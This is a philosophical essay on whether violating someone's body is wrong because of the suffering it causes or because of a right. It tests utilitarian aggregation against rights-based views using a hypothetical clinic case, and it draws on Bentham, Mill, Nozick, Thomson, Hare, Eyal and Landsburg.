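# Is violating someone's body wrong because of the suffering it causes or because of a right? The dispute over utilitarian aggregation

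## The question and the cases used to test it

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, with everyone's gains and losses counting equally. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick gave it its classic form in Britain in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Because the theory adds all gains and losses into one total, a large enough gain to some people can make up for any kind of loss to someone else. Critics have often challenged this implication using cases where the loss is the violation of a person's body.

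Most people think it is wrong to touch, cut or sexually use someone who has not agreed, even if others would enjoy the result. Philosophers who share this view disagree about why it is wrong. Some say it is wrong because of the suffering it causes or might cause. Others say it violates a person's right over their own body, which holds even if the person feels nothing and never learns what happened.

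### Adding up well-being

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, classic utilitarians held that an act is right if and only if the total good for everyone minus the total bad for everyone is greater than for any other act open to the agent. They took good to be pleasure and bad to be pain. An act that pleases most people fails this test if a few lose more than the many gain, so the slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" misstates the rule. Philosophers call adding gains and losses across different people to get one total that settles what to do "aggregation".

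The same entry separates eleven claims within classic utilitarianism and notes that most pairs of them are logically independent, so a philosopher can drop one and keep the rest. Several of these changes affect how the theory treats violations of the body. Some theorists add up the goods within each person's life but refuse to add them across lives. Some deny that every pleasure is valuable, because a sadist's enjoyment of whipping a victim seems worthless. Others replace pleasure with the satisfaction of desires. People mostly desire states of affairs rather than sensations, so on that theory an event can leave someone worse off even if they never hear about it.

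Utilitarians disagree about how to judge acts whose results depend on chance. Suppose Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes and kills the teenager. Utilitarians who judge acts by their actual consequences hold that Alice acted wrongly, though some add that she deserves no blame. Others judge an act by the results one could expect when doing it. They calculate expected suffering by multiplying each possible amount of suffering by its probability and adding the products. *Instrumental Judgment and Expectational Consequentialism*, an online essay from Reducing Suffering, gives the example of a doctor choosing between two procedures. The first causes 10 minutes of pain for certain. The second has a 90% chance of causing none and a 10% chance of causing 20 minutes. The expected pain is 10 minutes for the first and 2 for the second, so the doctor should choose the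 second, and that choice remains correct even if the patient then has 20 minutes of pain.

### The Audience case

Many of the philosophical examples involve killing or sexual violation, and their horror can distract readers from their structure. In a milder case with the same structure, a clinic lets *n* paying strangers handle the hands and face of an anaesthetised patient who has not agreed. Each stranger gains 1 unit of pleasure. The patient loses 10,000 units on finding out, which has probability *p*, and otherwise loses nothing. The expected total is therefore *n* − 10,000*p*. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, the total is positive whenever there are more than 10,000 strangers, even if the patient is certain to find out.

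The calculation depends on two stipulations. First, nobody else gains or loses. The fee only moves money from the strangers to the clinic, and no other patient hears of the practice and becomes afraid. Second, the clinic's only alternative is to send the strangers away, which gives a total of zero. A utilitarian compares an act with every alternative to it. If the clinic could hire a willing volunteer, the strangers would get the same pleasure at no risk to anyone, and the utilitarian would condemn the use of the patient without needing to appeal to rights.

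The best-known objection of this kind comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain enormously more from any sacrifice of other people than those people lose. Maximising the total then seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster, which Nozick found unacceptable. The Audience case instead has a crowd of beneficiaries with tiny gains, and this difference helps the critic. A standard reply to Nozick, which Derek Parfit made in 1984, is that nobody can really imagine one life going so well that it outweighs all the others. In the Audience case, each stranger in the clinic needs only an ordinary small pleasure, and a crowd of 10,001 is easy to imagine.

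Chappell, in *Negative Utility Monsters* (2021), argues that the monster objection combines several worries: how much morality may demand of people, whether rights are violated, and, peculiar to the monster, that a single individual should not trump everyone else. To isolate this last worry, Chappell describes a monster that starts out in constant agony and asks who should receive some unowned resources. A resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this monster a year of torture. Giving the monster everything looks plausible in this case, and Chappell concludes that Nozick's original case draws much of its force from the ordinary thought that benefits matter more to those who are worse off.

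That is a good reply to the monster case, but it does little to justify what happens in the clinic. Chappell deliberately left rights out by using unowned resources, whereas the patient's hands and face belong to the patient, and the strangers are not in agony.

### Rights, and how they differ from harm

The kind of right at issue here is a claim, which pairs with a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* follows the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld in defining a claim: person A has a claim that person B do something if and only if B owes A a duty to do it. An employee's claim to wages, for example, pairs with the employer's duty to pay. The duty can also be to refrain from something, and everyone can owe it, as with a child's claim against abuse. Rights over the body are among the standard examples of rights. Rights may be legal, based on a society's laws, or moral, based on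 moral reasons. Only moral rights matter here, so a law permitting the clinic's business would not settle the dispute.

Because the duty is owed to a particular person, breaking it without justification wrongs that person and gives them a complaint that bystanders lack. The holder of a right can also waive it by consenting. Other people normally cannot waive it on the holder's behalf, so paying the clinic gives the strangers no permission that the patient had not already given.

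The strangers commit what some philosophers call a bodily trespass, which is touching or significantly altering someone's body without consent or forfeiture. (Forfeiture means losing a right through one's own conduct, as an attacker may lose the right not to be pushed away.) A trespass need not harm anyone. Writers who object to it sometimes speak of bodily autonomy, a person's authority to decide what others do to and with their body, and sometimes of bodily integrity, the body's standing as something others may not interfere with. The two ideas often appear together, but autonomy is somewhat harder to apply to an unconscious patient, who is making no decision at that moment that anyone could override.

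A person can have a right even if acting against it is not always wrong. Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977) distinguished infringing a right, which is acting against it, from violating a right, which is acting against it wrongly. Later writers adopted these terms. In her example, a child will die without a drug, and the only supply within reach is in a locked box on the porch of an owner who is out of town. Thomson held that someone who breaks the box and takes the drug infringes the owner's rights but does not violate them.

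One could object that the owner never had a right covering such emergencies, only a right that others leave the box alone when no child's life is at stake. Thomson answered that the rescuers must at least offer to pay for the box and the drug, and she asked why they would owe anything if they had infringed no right. Rights also differ in stringency, or how much it takes to justify infringing them. The child's need overrides the owner's property rights but would not override the owner's right not to be killed.

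Harm is a separate concept. On the most common definition, as Carlson (2018) formulates it, an event harms a person overall if and only if that person would have been better off had it not occurred. Such counterfactual accounts dominate the field, according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), which announces a paper by Adam Wingårdh that adds to the many objections against them. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh 2022) sets out the main rivals, on which a person is harmed by becoming worse off than before or by being badly off. If only experience counts towards well-being, the choice among these accounts hardly matters for a patient who never finds out about the violation, because that patient wakes no worse off than they would have been, no worse off than before, and not badly off.

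So a person can have a right infringed without suffering harm. A person can also be harmed without having a right infringed, as when a baker opens a better shop across the road and ruins the old baker. Thomson remarks in *Causality and Rights* that nobody believes causing harm entails infringing a right. If the strangers wrong a patient whom they leave no worse off, they commit a harmless wrong, and a large part of the dispute is whether such wrongs exist.

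### Two questions, not one

People who object to the clinic usually say that the patient is not there to be used, however many people enjoy it. This objection combines two claims, one about what makes the act wrong and one about what stops the crowd's pleasure from outweighing that wrong. As the table shows, a position on the first claim does not settle the second, or the reverse.

| What makes the act wrong? | Enough gains to others can outweigh it | Adding up gains to others cannot outweigh it |
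|---|---|---|
| The suffering it causes or risks | Classic utilitarians | Taurek: suffering does not add across people |
| A right of the victim | Thomson: rights can give way without being violated | Nozick: rights as side constraints |

The top right cell surprises people most. John Taurek's *Should the numbers count?* (1977) discusses whom to rescue, not violations, but its central claim carries over. Taurek holds that the minor headaches of a great many people do not add up to anyone's having a migraine. Chapman's *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) compares five people who each suffer an amount *x* with one person who suffers 5*x*. It distinguishes helping the five, which reduces the number of people who suffer, from helping the one, which reduces suffering itself. Applied to the clinic, the thought is that the patient stands to lose 10,000 units while no stranger stands to gain more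 than 1, and this objection does not depend on a right.

In the bottom left cell, the right explains the wrong but can be outweighed. Many deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong for reasons other than their results, accept what Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls threshold constraints, which are prohibitions that hold only up to a certain point. The bottom right cell contains prohibitions with no such point. A side constraint limits what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, even preventing similar wrongs. Nozick was less firm than his place in the table suggests, since he left open whether the constraints might yield to avert what he called "catastrophic moral horror".

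People conflate the two questions partly because the same argument can apply to both. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, an essay on the website utilitarianism.net, quotes Nozick's complaint about the person whom others sacrifice: "He does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice." This can be a reason to believe in a right against such treatment, and also a reason to distrust any sum in which one person's pleasure cancels another's pain.

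Small changes to the Audience case show where the positions differ. In one version, a single utility monster replaces the crowd and gains 20,000 units from touching the patient's hand. Refusing to add across people no longer gives a reason against the touching, because one person's gain is larger than another's loss. In the other version, the ordinary strangers remain but *p* falls to 1 in 20,000. The patient's expected suffering is now half a unit, less than the pleasure of a single stranger, so someone who thinks the touching is wrong only because of expected suffering has no objection left, whether or not they add across people. A side constraint forbids the touching in both versions. Thomson's position is harder to read off the table, because in her example a child's life overrides the right, which does not imply that pleasure could.

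### What the cases vary

Philosophers test these positions by changing one feature of a case and asking whether the verdict changes. The first feature is the victim's suffering. Setting *p* to zero gives a case in which the patient never learns of the act. If the act still seems wrong, suffering does not easily explain why, unless the explanation is the risk that such acts generally carry.

The cases can also vary whether there is contact with the body. If the strangers only look at the patient through a window or handle the patient's coat, they may still infringe rights to privacy or property, but they do not trespass on the body. A writer who thinks the body is special needs to explain what touching adds.

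The number of beneficiaries in a case can range from one to a billion. If the verdict is the same at every number, either the gains do not add up across people or something other than their sum determines the verdict.

A stranger might enjoy the feel of a sleeping person's hand or, less innocently, the fact that the person has not agreed to be touched. Some theorists who would count the first pleasure give the second no weight.

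Suppose instead that touching the patient's hand once would cure a fatal disease. Many people who would turn away the paying strangers would hesitate to turn away the dying. They would then have to say whether the right has been outweighed or was never as strong as they thought.

The most famous case in this literature changes nearly all of these features at once. In Transplant, a surgeon can save five dying patients by cutting up a healthy one for organs. The victim dies, the surgery is much more invasive than a stranger's touch, and only five people benefit, each by being saved from death. Most people condemn the surgeon, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) assumes this when it uses the case to show what consequentialists seem to permit. But that verdict may rest on the right not to be killed, which is about as stringent as any right, so it is weak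 evidence about what a stranger may do to a sleeping patient's hand.

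## The view that the wrong lies in suffering, actual or expected

A utilitarian can condemn the clinic without believing that patients have a right over their own hands. On the simplest version of the view, the strangers act wrongly if the suffering they cause or risk is greater than the pleasure they get, and nothing else about the patient's body matters. This view relies only on the claim that suffering is bad, which nearly everyone accepts. It also explains why some trespasses are worse than others. An operation without consent, for example, hurts and frightens people far more than a jostle on a crowded bus.

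### Bentham and Mill on rights

Bentham denied that anyone has rights of the kind the patient might claim. In his *Critique of the Doctrine of Inalienable, Natural Rights*, he attacked the French revolutionaries' declaration that people have rights by nature, which no government may take away. He argued that rights come from law, so people who live without government have none. He accepted that their lives are worse without rights and that this gives them a reason to wish for rights, but he said that a reason to wish for a right is not a right, just as "hunger is not bread". He called natural rights "simple nonsense", and natural rights that no government could abolish "nonsense upon stilts".

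Bentham thought a society should keep a right as long as it does more good than harm, and abolish it when abolition would do more good. He insisted on applying this test to a particular right at a particular time, not to vague headings such as liberty. A law that lets patients decide who handles them would almost certainly pass this test. But without such a law, in Bentham's view, patients don't have that right, though they have a good reason to want it.

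Bentham's argument works better against the French declaration than against moral rights in general. On Hohfeld's definition, a person has a claim whenever someone owes them a duty, and utilitarians believe that people have moral duties that no legislature created. They cannot easily accept a duty to the patient that holds even when keeping it does less good than breaking it. H. J. McCloskey, an opponent of utilitarianism, agreed with Bentham about this. In a chapter of Frey's collection *Utility and Rights* (1984), he argued that utilitarians can treat individuals only as instruments of the greatest good, whose rights change from one situation to the next.

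Mill kept the idea of a moral right but based it on utility. In the last chapter of *Utilitarianism*, he wrote that to have a right is to have "something which society ought to defend me in the possession of", and the only reason he could give for why society ought to do so was general utility. He held, for example, that people have a right to whatever they can earn in fair competition, because society should protect that competition, but no right to three hundred pounds a year, even if they happen to earn it.

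Mill thought the main benefit of rights was security. Some people need goods that others can do without, but everyone needs security. If anyone stronger could take everything from us at any moment, only the pleasure of the present would be worth having. Mill believed this explains why rights feel absolute and unlike ordinary interests, although both rest on the same foundation.

This gives the patient a much better complaint than Bentham allowed. Surgery patients have to lie unconscious among strangers, and people could hardly agree to that if they had to wonder what might be done to them. Mill also held that injustice wrongs some particular person, and here that person is the patient. His account fits less well when the patient never finds out, because he thought every violation of a right involved a hurt to some identifiable person, along with a demand for punishment.

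### The break-even point

The simple total for the Audience case, *n* − 10,000*p*, includes no loss except the patient's. In a real town, if word got out, future patients would fear anaesthesia and some would put off operations they needed. Let *F* stand for this fear and distrust, in the same units and weighted by its probability. The expected total is then *n* − 10,000*p* − *F*, and a utilitarian condemns the clinic whenever this is negative.

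Suppose the patient has a 1% chance of finding out and *F* is 60. The patient's expected suffering is 100 units, so the break-even point is 160 strangers.

| Strangers (*n*) | Chance of discovery (*p*) | Fear spread to others (*F*) | Expected total | Utilitarian verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 60 | −60 | Wrong |
| 160 | 1% | 60 | 0 | Neither better nor worse than refusing |
| 500 | 1% | 60 | +340 | Required |
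| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Required |

The verdict in the third row is "required" and not merely "permitted" because sending the strangers away would do less good.

In the case with 100 strangers, the patient never finds out in 99 of every 100 clinics. A utilitarian who judges acts by their expected suffering still condemns the trespass in all 100. Wrongful trespasses that happen to hurt nobody are therefore no objection to this view. Driving home drunk is likewise wrong because of the suffering it risks, even if the driver arrives safely.

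The other rows are harder to defend. As long as the expected loss stays fixed, a large enough crowd outweighs it. If *F* were a million, 1,000,101 strangers would be enough. And if the patient cannot find out and nobody else becomes afraid, the view implies that the clinic should admit even a single stranger with a mild liking for hands.

A utilitarian can fairly object that the loss would not stay fixed, because each extra stranger is one more person who might talk. Suppose each has an independent 1% chance of letting the patient know. A single stranger gains 1 unit and exposes the patient to an expected loss of 100. With 500 strangers, the patient is more than 99% likely to find out, and the expected loss is about 9,934 units. The crowd has to approach 10,000 before its total pleasure equals the expected loss. This makes the prohibition much stronger than the table suggests, but a large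 enough crowd still overrides it, because the patient's chance of finding out cannot exceed 1. No crowd would be large enough only if the fear spread to other people grew by at least one unit for every stranger admitted.

### Consent and trust in medicine

Nobody has measured *F* for a clinic like this one, but there is evidence from medicine that distrust does harm. The bioethicist Nir Eyal has used this kind of harm to defend the rules that protect participants in medical research. Many ethicists see those rules as a rejection of utilitarianism, since scientists could develop some treatments faster by experimenting on people who are in no position to refuse. Eyal argues that such experiments would do far more harm than good. People who distrust doctors stay out of trials, ignore medical advice, and may refuse to register as organ donors for fear that doctors would let them die.

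In *Using informed consent to save trust* (2012), Eyal set out the simplest form of the argument. People need to trust doctors in order to seek advice, follow it and volunteer for research, so it is usually wrong to endanger that trust. Coercion, deception and manipulation seriously endanger it, so doctors should obtain consent. Eyal cited evidence that patients who feel less involved in decisions are more likely to leave a doctor's practice within a year. He also described many African Americans' distrust of medicine, which partly accounts for fewer visits to doctors and lower rates of organ donation. Its causes include slavery and the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades.

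If a scandal at the clinic would leave a million people one unit worse off each, even a 1% chance of scandal adds 10,000 to *F*. The break-even point in the example then rises from 160 strangers to 10,160.

Eyal's second utilitarian argument comes from Mill's defence of individual liberty. People usually know and care most about their own good, and deciding for oneself is good in itself. A rule that gives everyone a veto may do the most good in the long run, even if a veto sometimes leaves a patient worse off. If deciding for oneself has value of its own, the anaesthetised patient loses something even when *p* and *F* are zero. A utilitarian who sets that loss at 5 units would turn away up to 4 strangers. This helps the utilitarian a little, but the loss is no longer a form of suffering, and the benefit to six strangers would still outweigh it.

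Eyal does not think trust can justify all ordinary beliefs about consent. He imagines a nurse alone at night with a sleeping patient who has refused a drug. The nurse could add it to the drip without leaving a trace, and it would probably improve the patient's life. Most people think this would be wrong, and the late hour seems irrelevant. But if nobody ever finds out, public trust does not suffer. One could reply that the law cannot openly permit secret treatment at night without alarming everyone. Eyal answers that this explains why the law should forbid it, but does not settle whether the nurse should do it.

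The philosopher Dan Wikler suggested to Eyal a better reply, which resembles an older idea of R. F. Harrod's. Some acts that seem undetectable come to light anyway, and the public may then conclude that doctors do such things all the time, so doctors should never take the risk. Eyal objects that by the same reasoning a perfectly rational egoist would never cheat, however safe it seemed, which is plainly false. Sometimes the chance of discovery is so small that the expected benefit of cheating outweighs the risk, and the same can be true of secret treatment.

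He also points out that doctors who respect a refusal only to preserve public trust are withholding care they think valuable from one patient for the benefit of others. The clinic case has the same problem. In the 100-stranger example, the patient's own expected suffering equals the strangers' pleasure, so only the 60 units lost by other people make the act wrong.

Eyal concluded that either the trust argument or common sense needs revising, and perhaps both. Torbjörn Tännsjö, one of the utilitarians he had criticised, replied in *Utilitarianism and informed consent* (2014) that his own argument succeeds in defending informed consent in roughly its current form. Sissela Bok, who had often defended consent by appeal to trust, agreed with Eyal in *Trust but verify* that trust alone cannot justify it. She added that patients have good reason to be sceptical of health systems. A defence like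 Tännsjö's can justify consent as an institution without establishing what the nurse should do at night.

### Judging by what one could expect

Since the nurse and the clinic might escape discovery, utilitarians often reply that a lucky result does not excuse a bad gamble. In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the Australian utilitarian J. J. C. Smart proposed calling an act "right" if it in fact has the best results, and "rational" if it is likely to have them on the available evidence. On Smart's terms, the clinic that admits 100 strangers and escapes discovery has done the right thing irrationally. That sounds strange, but it still allows Smart to criticize the clinic for taking the gamble.

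In *The Rights Objection*, an online textbook chapter, MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023) go further and call such gambles reckless. They are discussing the surgeon in Transplant, but the reasoning also applies to clinics. If acts of a certain kind usually have terrible results, someone planning one seldom has good grounds for thinking that this time is different, and most people who have thought so were mistaken. If clinics that feel certain of secrecy are wrong one time in fifty, a clinic that feels certain should set *p* at 2%, and the expected loss to its patient is 200 units.

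This is a strong reason never to run such a clinic in real life, but it does not count against a clinic whose evidence of secrecy really is conclusive. Frey makes the same point about killing in his introduction to *Utility and Rights*. If a utilitarian objects to killing only because of its effects on other people, the objection disappears when those effects do not arise or can be neutralised.

Smart accepted this conclusion in several cases. In one, a Frenchman in wartime England secretly heats his home above the limit the government has asked for, while nearly everyone else complies. Smart held that he ought to do so if he can keep it secret, and that others ought to punish him if they find out. In McCloskey's case, a sheriff can prevent riots that would kill hundreds only by framing and executing an innocent man. Smart first replied that the truth might come out and destroy respect for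 the law. McCloskey then stipulated that the sheriff has excellent evidence that it would not, and Smart conceded that a consistent utilitarian must tell him to frame and execute the man. Smart was unhappy with this, and equally unhappy with letting hundreds die painfully. The clinic's defenders cannot appeal to anything as serious as hundreds of deaths, so a utilitarian ought to find their case more embarrassing.

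### Rules that everyone can know

Rule utilitarians ask which rules would do the most good if people generally accepted them, and condemn acts that break those rules. A rule that let clinics sell access to patients whenever they expected the benefits to outweigh the harm would work badly, because clinics would profit from underestimating the risk. A flat ban would work better, and a clinic would break it even if it handled patients secretly.

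Smart asked why the clinic should obey the rule if it knows that breaking it will do more good on this occasion, and he called such obedience "law worship". A flat ban may also not be the best rule. Suppose the ban had one exception, for cases in which nobody will ever find out. If everyone applied it correctly, patients would suffer no more than under a flat ban, and strangers would have some extra pleasure. The rule with the exception therefore looks better, and it permits the secret act.

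Brad Hooker, a leading defender of this kind of theory, argues in *Publicity in morality* (2010) that moral rules must be suitable for public acknowledgement and for teaching to children. Patients would therefore learn of an exception for undetectable handling and know that it might apply to them. If a million patients a year each lost a twentieth of a unit worrying about it, the total loss would be 50,000 units a year. On this version, rule utilitarianism does forbid the secret act.

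Hooker was replying to *Secrecy in consequentialism* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2010), which defended a view of Sidgwick's. Sidgwick thought that an act that would otherwise be wrong may be right if done in secret, and that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly secret too. Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer replied that consequentialism seems to imply Sidgwick's view, and that admitting this helps explain how someone can accept the theory and still disapprove of some of its implications. The two sides later moved closer. According to Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer concede that people should use rules to make moral decisions.

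The publicity requirement creates a problem for rule utilitarians. If it rests on utility, Sidgwick can point to secret exceptions that would do more good than harm. If it rests on something else, such as the justification people owe one another, then suffering is not the whole explanation of the wrong. Enough small pleasures could also justify a public exception. If strangers made more than 50,000 visits a year, with 1 unit of pleasure each time, the public exception would do more good than harm.

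### Hare's two levels of moral thinking

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher who taught Singer, tried to keep firm rights within a theory that counts everyone's preferences equally. He distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow simple general principles that they learned when young and need because they lack time and information. At the critical level, someone who knows all the facts imagines being each person affected in turn and gives equal weight to equal preferences. Hare called a being who could do this perfectly an archangel. He thought ordinary people can only approximate critical thinking and should mostly use it to choose which principles to live by.

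In his chapter of Frey's collection, Hare applies this to the body by imagining a man who intensely desires sex with a woman who has only a slight preference to refuse. Weighing those two preferences alone would favour the man. Hare holds that she is entitled to refuse, and that the law should protect her, because she has a right "not to have one's body interfered with". He derives this right by asking which principles would best serve everyone's interests if people generally accepted them. In a particular case, those principles may require giving one person's weak preference priority over another's strong one.

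Hare wanted people to be extremely reluctant to override such rights, and to feel bad when they did. He thought parents should bring up children to feel an aversion to breaking moral principles, and he pointed out that anyone who breaks them then suffers from this aversion. Unlike other replies to the Audience case, this one can make a bigger crowd worse, because if each stranger feels 2 units of shame, each loses more than they gain. But this reply depends entirely on the strangers' upbringing, and people who would pay to visit such a clinic may not have much shame.

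Hare addressed the objection from imaginary cases most directly in a 1979 article, *What Is Wrong with Slavery*. He described an island, Juba, where slaves live well enough that free but impoverished people from neighbouring Camaica regularly ask to join them. He refused to say that slavery must be wrong there because it violates fundamental human rights, since a utilitarian has to look at the facts. In the real world, he argued, masters would be unlikely to treat slaves humanely, and their power would gradually corrupt them until any advantages disappeared. He concluded that slavery is wrong because in practice it increases misery, and that people do well to hold a firm principle against it. Because that principle suits the world they live in, its failure to fit Juba does not count against it.

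A utilitarian can describe the secret clinic in the same way. The staff should refuse, because people who believe they have found a harmless exception are usually deceiving themselves, and because anyone willing to go ahead here would be dangerous elsewhere. Smart similarly argued that a utilitarian could consistently prefer to be someone who, in the sheriff's place, could not bring himself to do it. This is a good account of how people should think and what character they should have. But an archangel who knew that nobody would find out, and that the strangers felt no shame, would admit them. Hare can blame the staff for trusting their own judgement, but he could not object to an archangel who admitted the strangers.

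### Landsburg's question

In March 2013, after a widely reported rape case in Ohio, the American economist Steven Landsburg asked what would follow if the law considered only harm. His post *Censorship, Environmentalism and Steubenville*, on his blog The Big Questions, compared three people. The first is deeply distressed that others look at pornography. The second is deeply distressed that companies drill for oil in a wilderness she never means to visit. The third is sexually assaulted while unconscious, is not physically injured, and is traumatised on learning of it. Landsburg thought the law should ignore the first two people's distress, but he had trouble finding a good reason to treat the third differently, since all three harms were psychological. He also asked whether people who set the third case apart because the trauma is more severe would legalise the assault if the attackers made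 sure the victim never found out, which is the Audience case with *p* set to zero.

Landsburg also rejected the suggestion that the boundary of the body is special. Whenever a neighbour turns on a porch light, trillions of photons enter Landsburg's body, and the law ignores them because they do no harm. It would ignore them even if they caused him great distress. The example shows that some things can enter a body without consent and wrong no one. It is weak evidence that this is always so, because the neighbour is lighting a porch and Landsburg's body happens to be in the way, whereas the attackers and the clinic's strangers use the body itself.

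Many commenters replied that such acts carry a risk of harm even when they cause none. One compared them to drunk driving that injures nobody, and another to firing a gun over a deaf person's head. A third pointed out that if people knew there had been an unidentified victim, each would have to wonder whether it was them. These arguments are versions of *p* and *F*, and they explain well why no legislature should make Landsburg's exception. They don't settle his question about a case in which the victim never learns of the act, unless the risk remains in that case.

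Other commenters appealed to ownership. One imagined someone who takes a car, fills the tank, rotates the tyres and returns it. The owner may be no worse off, but the driver has still used the car without permission, and people own their bodies at least as surely as their cars. Landsburg replied that this settles nothing, because each of his three cases is a dispute about who should control something, whether a computer, a wilderness or a body. He was right that the word "property" does not explain why people should control their own bodies. But the three disputes are not equally open, since hardly anyone thinks that a stranger has as good a claim to a sleeping person's body as the sleeper has.

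After an angry reaction, Landsburg explained himself in *Blog Notes* the following month. He had left out the usual harm to victims because he considered it settled that this harm is terrible and deserves the law's attention, just as physicists leave out friction to study another force. He wanted a general rule for what the law should allow. He thought "Do anything that hurts nobody" was too strict, because driving on the Sabbath upsets some people. "Do anything that causes no direct physical harm" allows the driving, but it would also allow the assault, which he called grotesque. He presented this as an argument against the rule, and said that readers who took it for a defence of rape had misunderstood him.

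When one reader suggested that watching a stranger sleep would have made the same point less painfully, Landsburg agreed. When another pressed him to separate the victim's distress from the public's, he said that his instinct was to give the victim's heavy weight, but that he could not state a principle distinguishing it from the distress of the man who hates pornography. One obvious difference is that the victim is distressed about what someone did to the victim's own body, while the other man is distressed about what strangers do with theirs. Landsburg could not easily use this difference, because it makes the weight of the distress depend on who has authority over the body, and he had set out to explain that authority by the distress.

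## The view that the body is protected by a right of its own

Landsburg tried to explain a person's authority over their body by the distress people feel when others ignore it. Defenders of a right over the body reverse this explanation. They think a patient who learns about the clinic has good reason to be distressed because the strangers had already wronged them, and would have done so even if the patient had never found out.

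Defenders of this right disagree about where it comes from, so they reach different conclusions about unconscious people and about which acts it forbids.

### Constraints and self-ownership

Nozick rejected a theory he called a "utilitarianism of rights". Someone who holds it counts violations of rights where Bentham counted pains, and tries to keep the total as low as possible. Such a person would normally close the clinic. But suppose that strangers the clinic turns away will go to a rival across town, where the staff will let them handle five anaesthetised patients. Someone who only wants fewer violations should then hand over the one patient to protect the five. Nozick thought this still used one patient as a means to a better total. He held that rights are side constraints on what each person does, so the staff must refuse, whatever their rivals will do.

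Nozick's reason for this view came from Kant, who held that people are ends in themselves and that others may not treat them merely as means. Nozick added that there are only different people with their own lives, and no larger being, "society", that loses in one part of itself and gains in another.

Many philosophers find it puzzling that, if handling an unconscious patient is so bad, it is wrong to allow it once in order to prevent it five times. One answer appeals to inviolability, the status of someone whom others may not use in certain ways even for a good end. If morality forbids the staff to trade one patient for five, all six have this status, although the rival clinic will ignore it in five cases. None of them would have it if morality allowed the trade. *Personal Sovereignty and Our Moral Rights to Non-Interference* (2015) defends this answer. A consequentialist will ask what good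 the status does the five patients while strangers are handling them, and I doubt that the answer will satisfy anyone who starts from what happens to people.

Nozick also described people as owning themselves, an idea rooted in John Locke's claim that everyone has a property in their own person. Self-ownership explains well why harmless trespass on the body is wrong, because using someone's ordinary property without permission also wrongs them even when it does no harm, as with the car that came back with a full tank.

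But the comparison with ownership has implications that most defenders of the right don't want. Owners can usually sell what they own, and Nozick accepted that a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery. An owner's rights also cover every intrusion, however slight, so a neighbour's trivial pollution would seem to infringe your property rights in your skin, as Sobel points out in *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*. The legal philosophers John Gardner and Stephen Shute argued against the idea that people own their bodies. Landsburg's complaint also still applies, because saying that the patient owns their hands may only be another way of saying that the patient decides who touches them.

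### Thomson on trespass

Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, took the word "trespass" from early English law. If someone threw a log into the road and it hit a passer-by, the victim could sue for trespass without proving any damage. Someone who later tripped over the log had to bring a different action and ordinarily had to prove damage. Thomson used "trespass" for infringements in which one person directly intrudes on another's body. She included the clothes a person is wearing, because stroking the sleeve of a coat while Thomson's arm is in it is stroking Thomson, whereas stroking it on a hanger is stroking only the coat.

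Thomson then argued that neither harm nor insult explains why a trespass infringes a claim. If she goes round the dinner table and kisses a young man on the back of the neck, she infringes a claim of his without harming him. The kiss may well frighten him, but many things frighten people without infringing their claims. She took insult more seriously, since trespass often insults its victims deeply. But a victim who is asleep or in a coma may never find out, and another may welcome the act afterwards, as a man might if he learned that someone had cut off his leg to save his life. People can also insult each other without infringing any claim. If Thomson tells her neighbour how much she dislikes plastic garden ornaments and he lines his path with pink flamingoes, he insults her but infringes no claim of hers.

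Thomson rejected the alternative explanation that trespassers fail to respect their victims. She argued that nobody has a general right to respect, or to have others follow their wishes. If respecting people just means giving them what they have a right to, then respect depends on those rights and cannot explain them.

All this supports the view that harm, fear and insult are not the source of the right. It does not establish that the right exists, and Thomson did not say that it did. On her account, having a claim means that someone else is under a certain constraint, and she took it as given that, other things being equal, one person may not kiss another's neck without consent. A utilitarian such as Hare, who thinks people acquired this conviction because it is useful, has no reason to accept it as evidence about a case where following it does no good.

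Thomson argued that claims against trespass are fundamental. If a man owned a pair of shoes but had no claim against bodily intrusion, others would be forbidden to steal the shoes but free to wring his neck until he handed them over. His other rights would be worth very little. This is a strong argument for a claim against violence but a weaker one for a claim against harmless touching, because a right that covered only painful, injurious or coercive intrusions would protect his shoes just as well.

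Thomson looked for the source of these claims by asking how people would have to differ from us to lack them. She first considered Hobbes's state of nature, whose inhabitants are indifferent to one another. Their indifference may explain why they ignore each other's claims, but it does not follow that they have no claims.

Next she tried to describe a world in which act utilitarianism, the theory that everyone must always do what produces the most good, is true. The inhabitants' believing it would not be enough, since a surgeon and a healthy young man could both wrongly believe that the young man ought to give up his organs. Giving them up would have to be in the young man's own interest, and the same would have to hold for everyone and every sacrifice. Thomson concluded that such creatures would be like bees, and nothing would be good for any of them unless it was also good for the hive.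 Human beings, she argued, have "inherently individual interests", which, together with our ability to follow moral rules, are the source of our claims.

Utilitarians can accept that people's interests conflict, since they settle the conflicts by adding the interests up. So Thomson needs a further premise, that morality does not require people to give up their lives or bodies whenever others would gain more. She bases it on the judgment that the surgeon in Transplant must not operate. Conflicting interests alone cannot establish it, because Thomson herself held that if she attacks her neighbour's flamingoes and he can stop her only by shooting her in the foot, he has to let her smash them, although that is not in his interest.

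Thomson was willing to say that people own their bodies, because their rights over their bodies resemble an owner's rights over a typewriter. If she sold her typewriter, all of her would be left, but it is hard to say what would be left if she sold her body. She therefore called the body a person's "First Property" and everything else they own "Second Property". For her, ownership is only a cluster of claims, privileges and powers. Calling the body property therefore summarises the patient's rights, which she had already traced to a different source.

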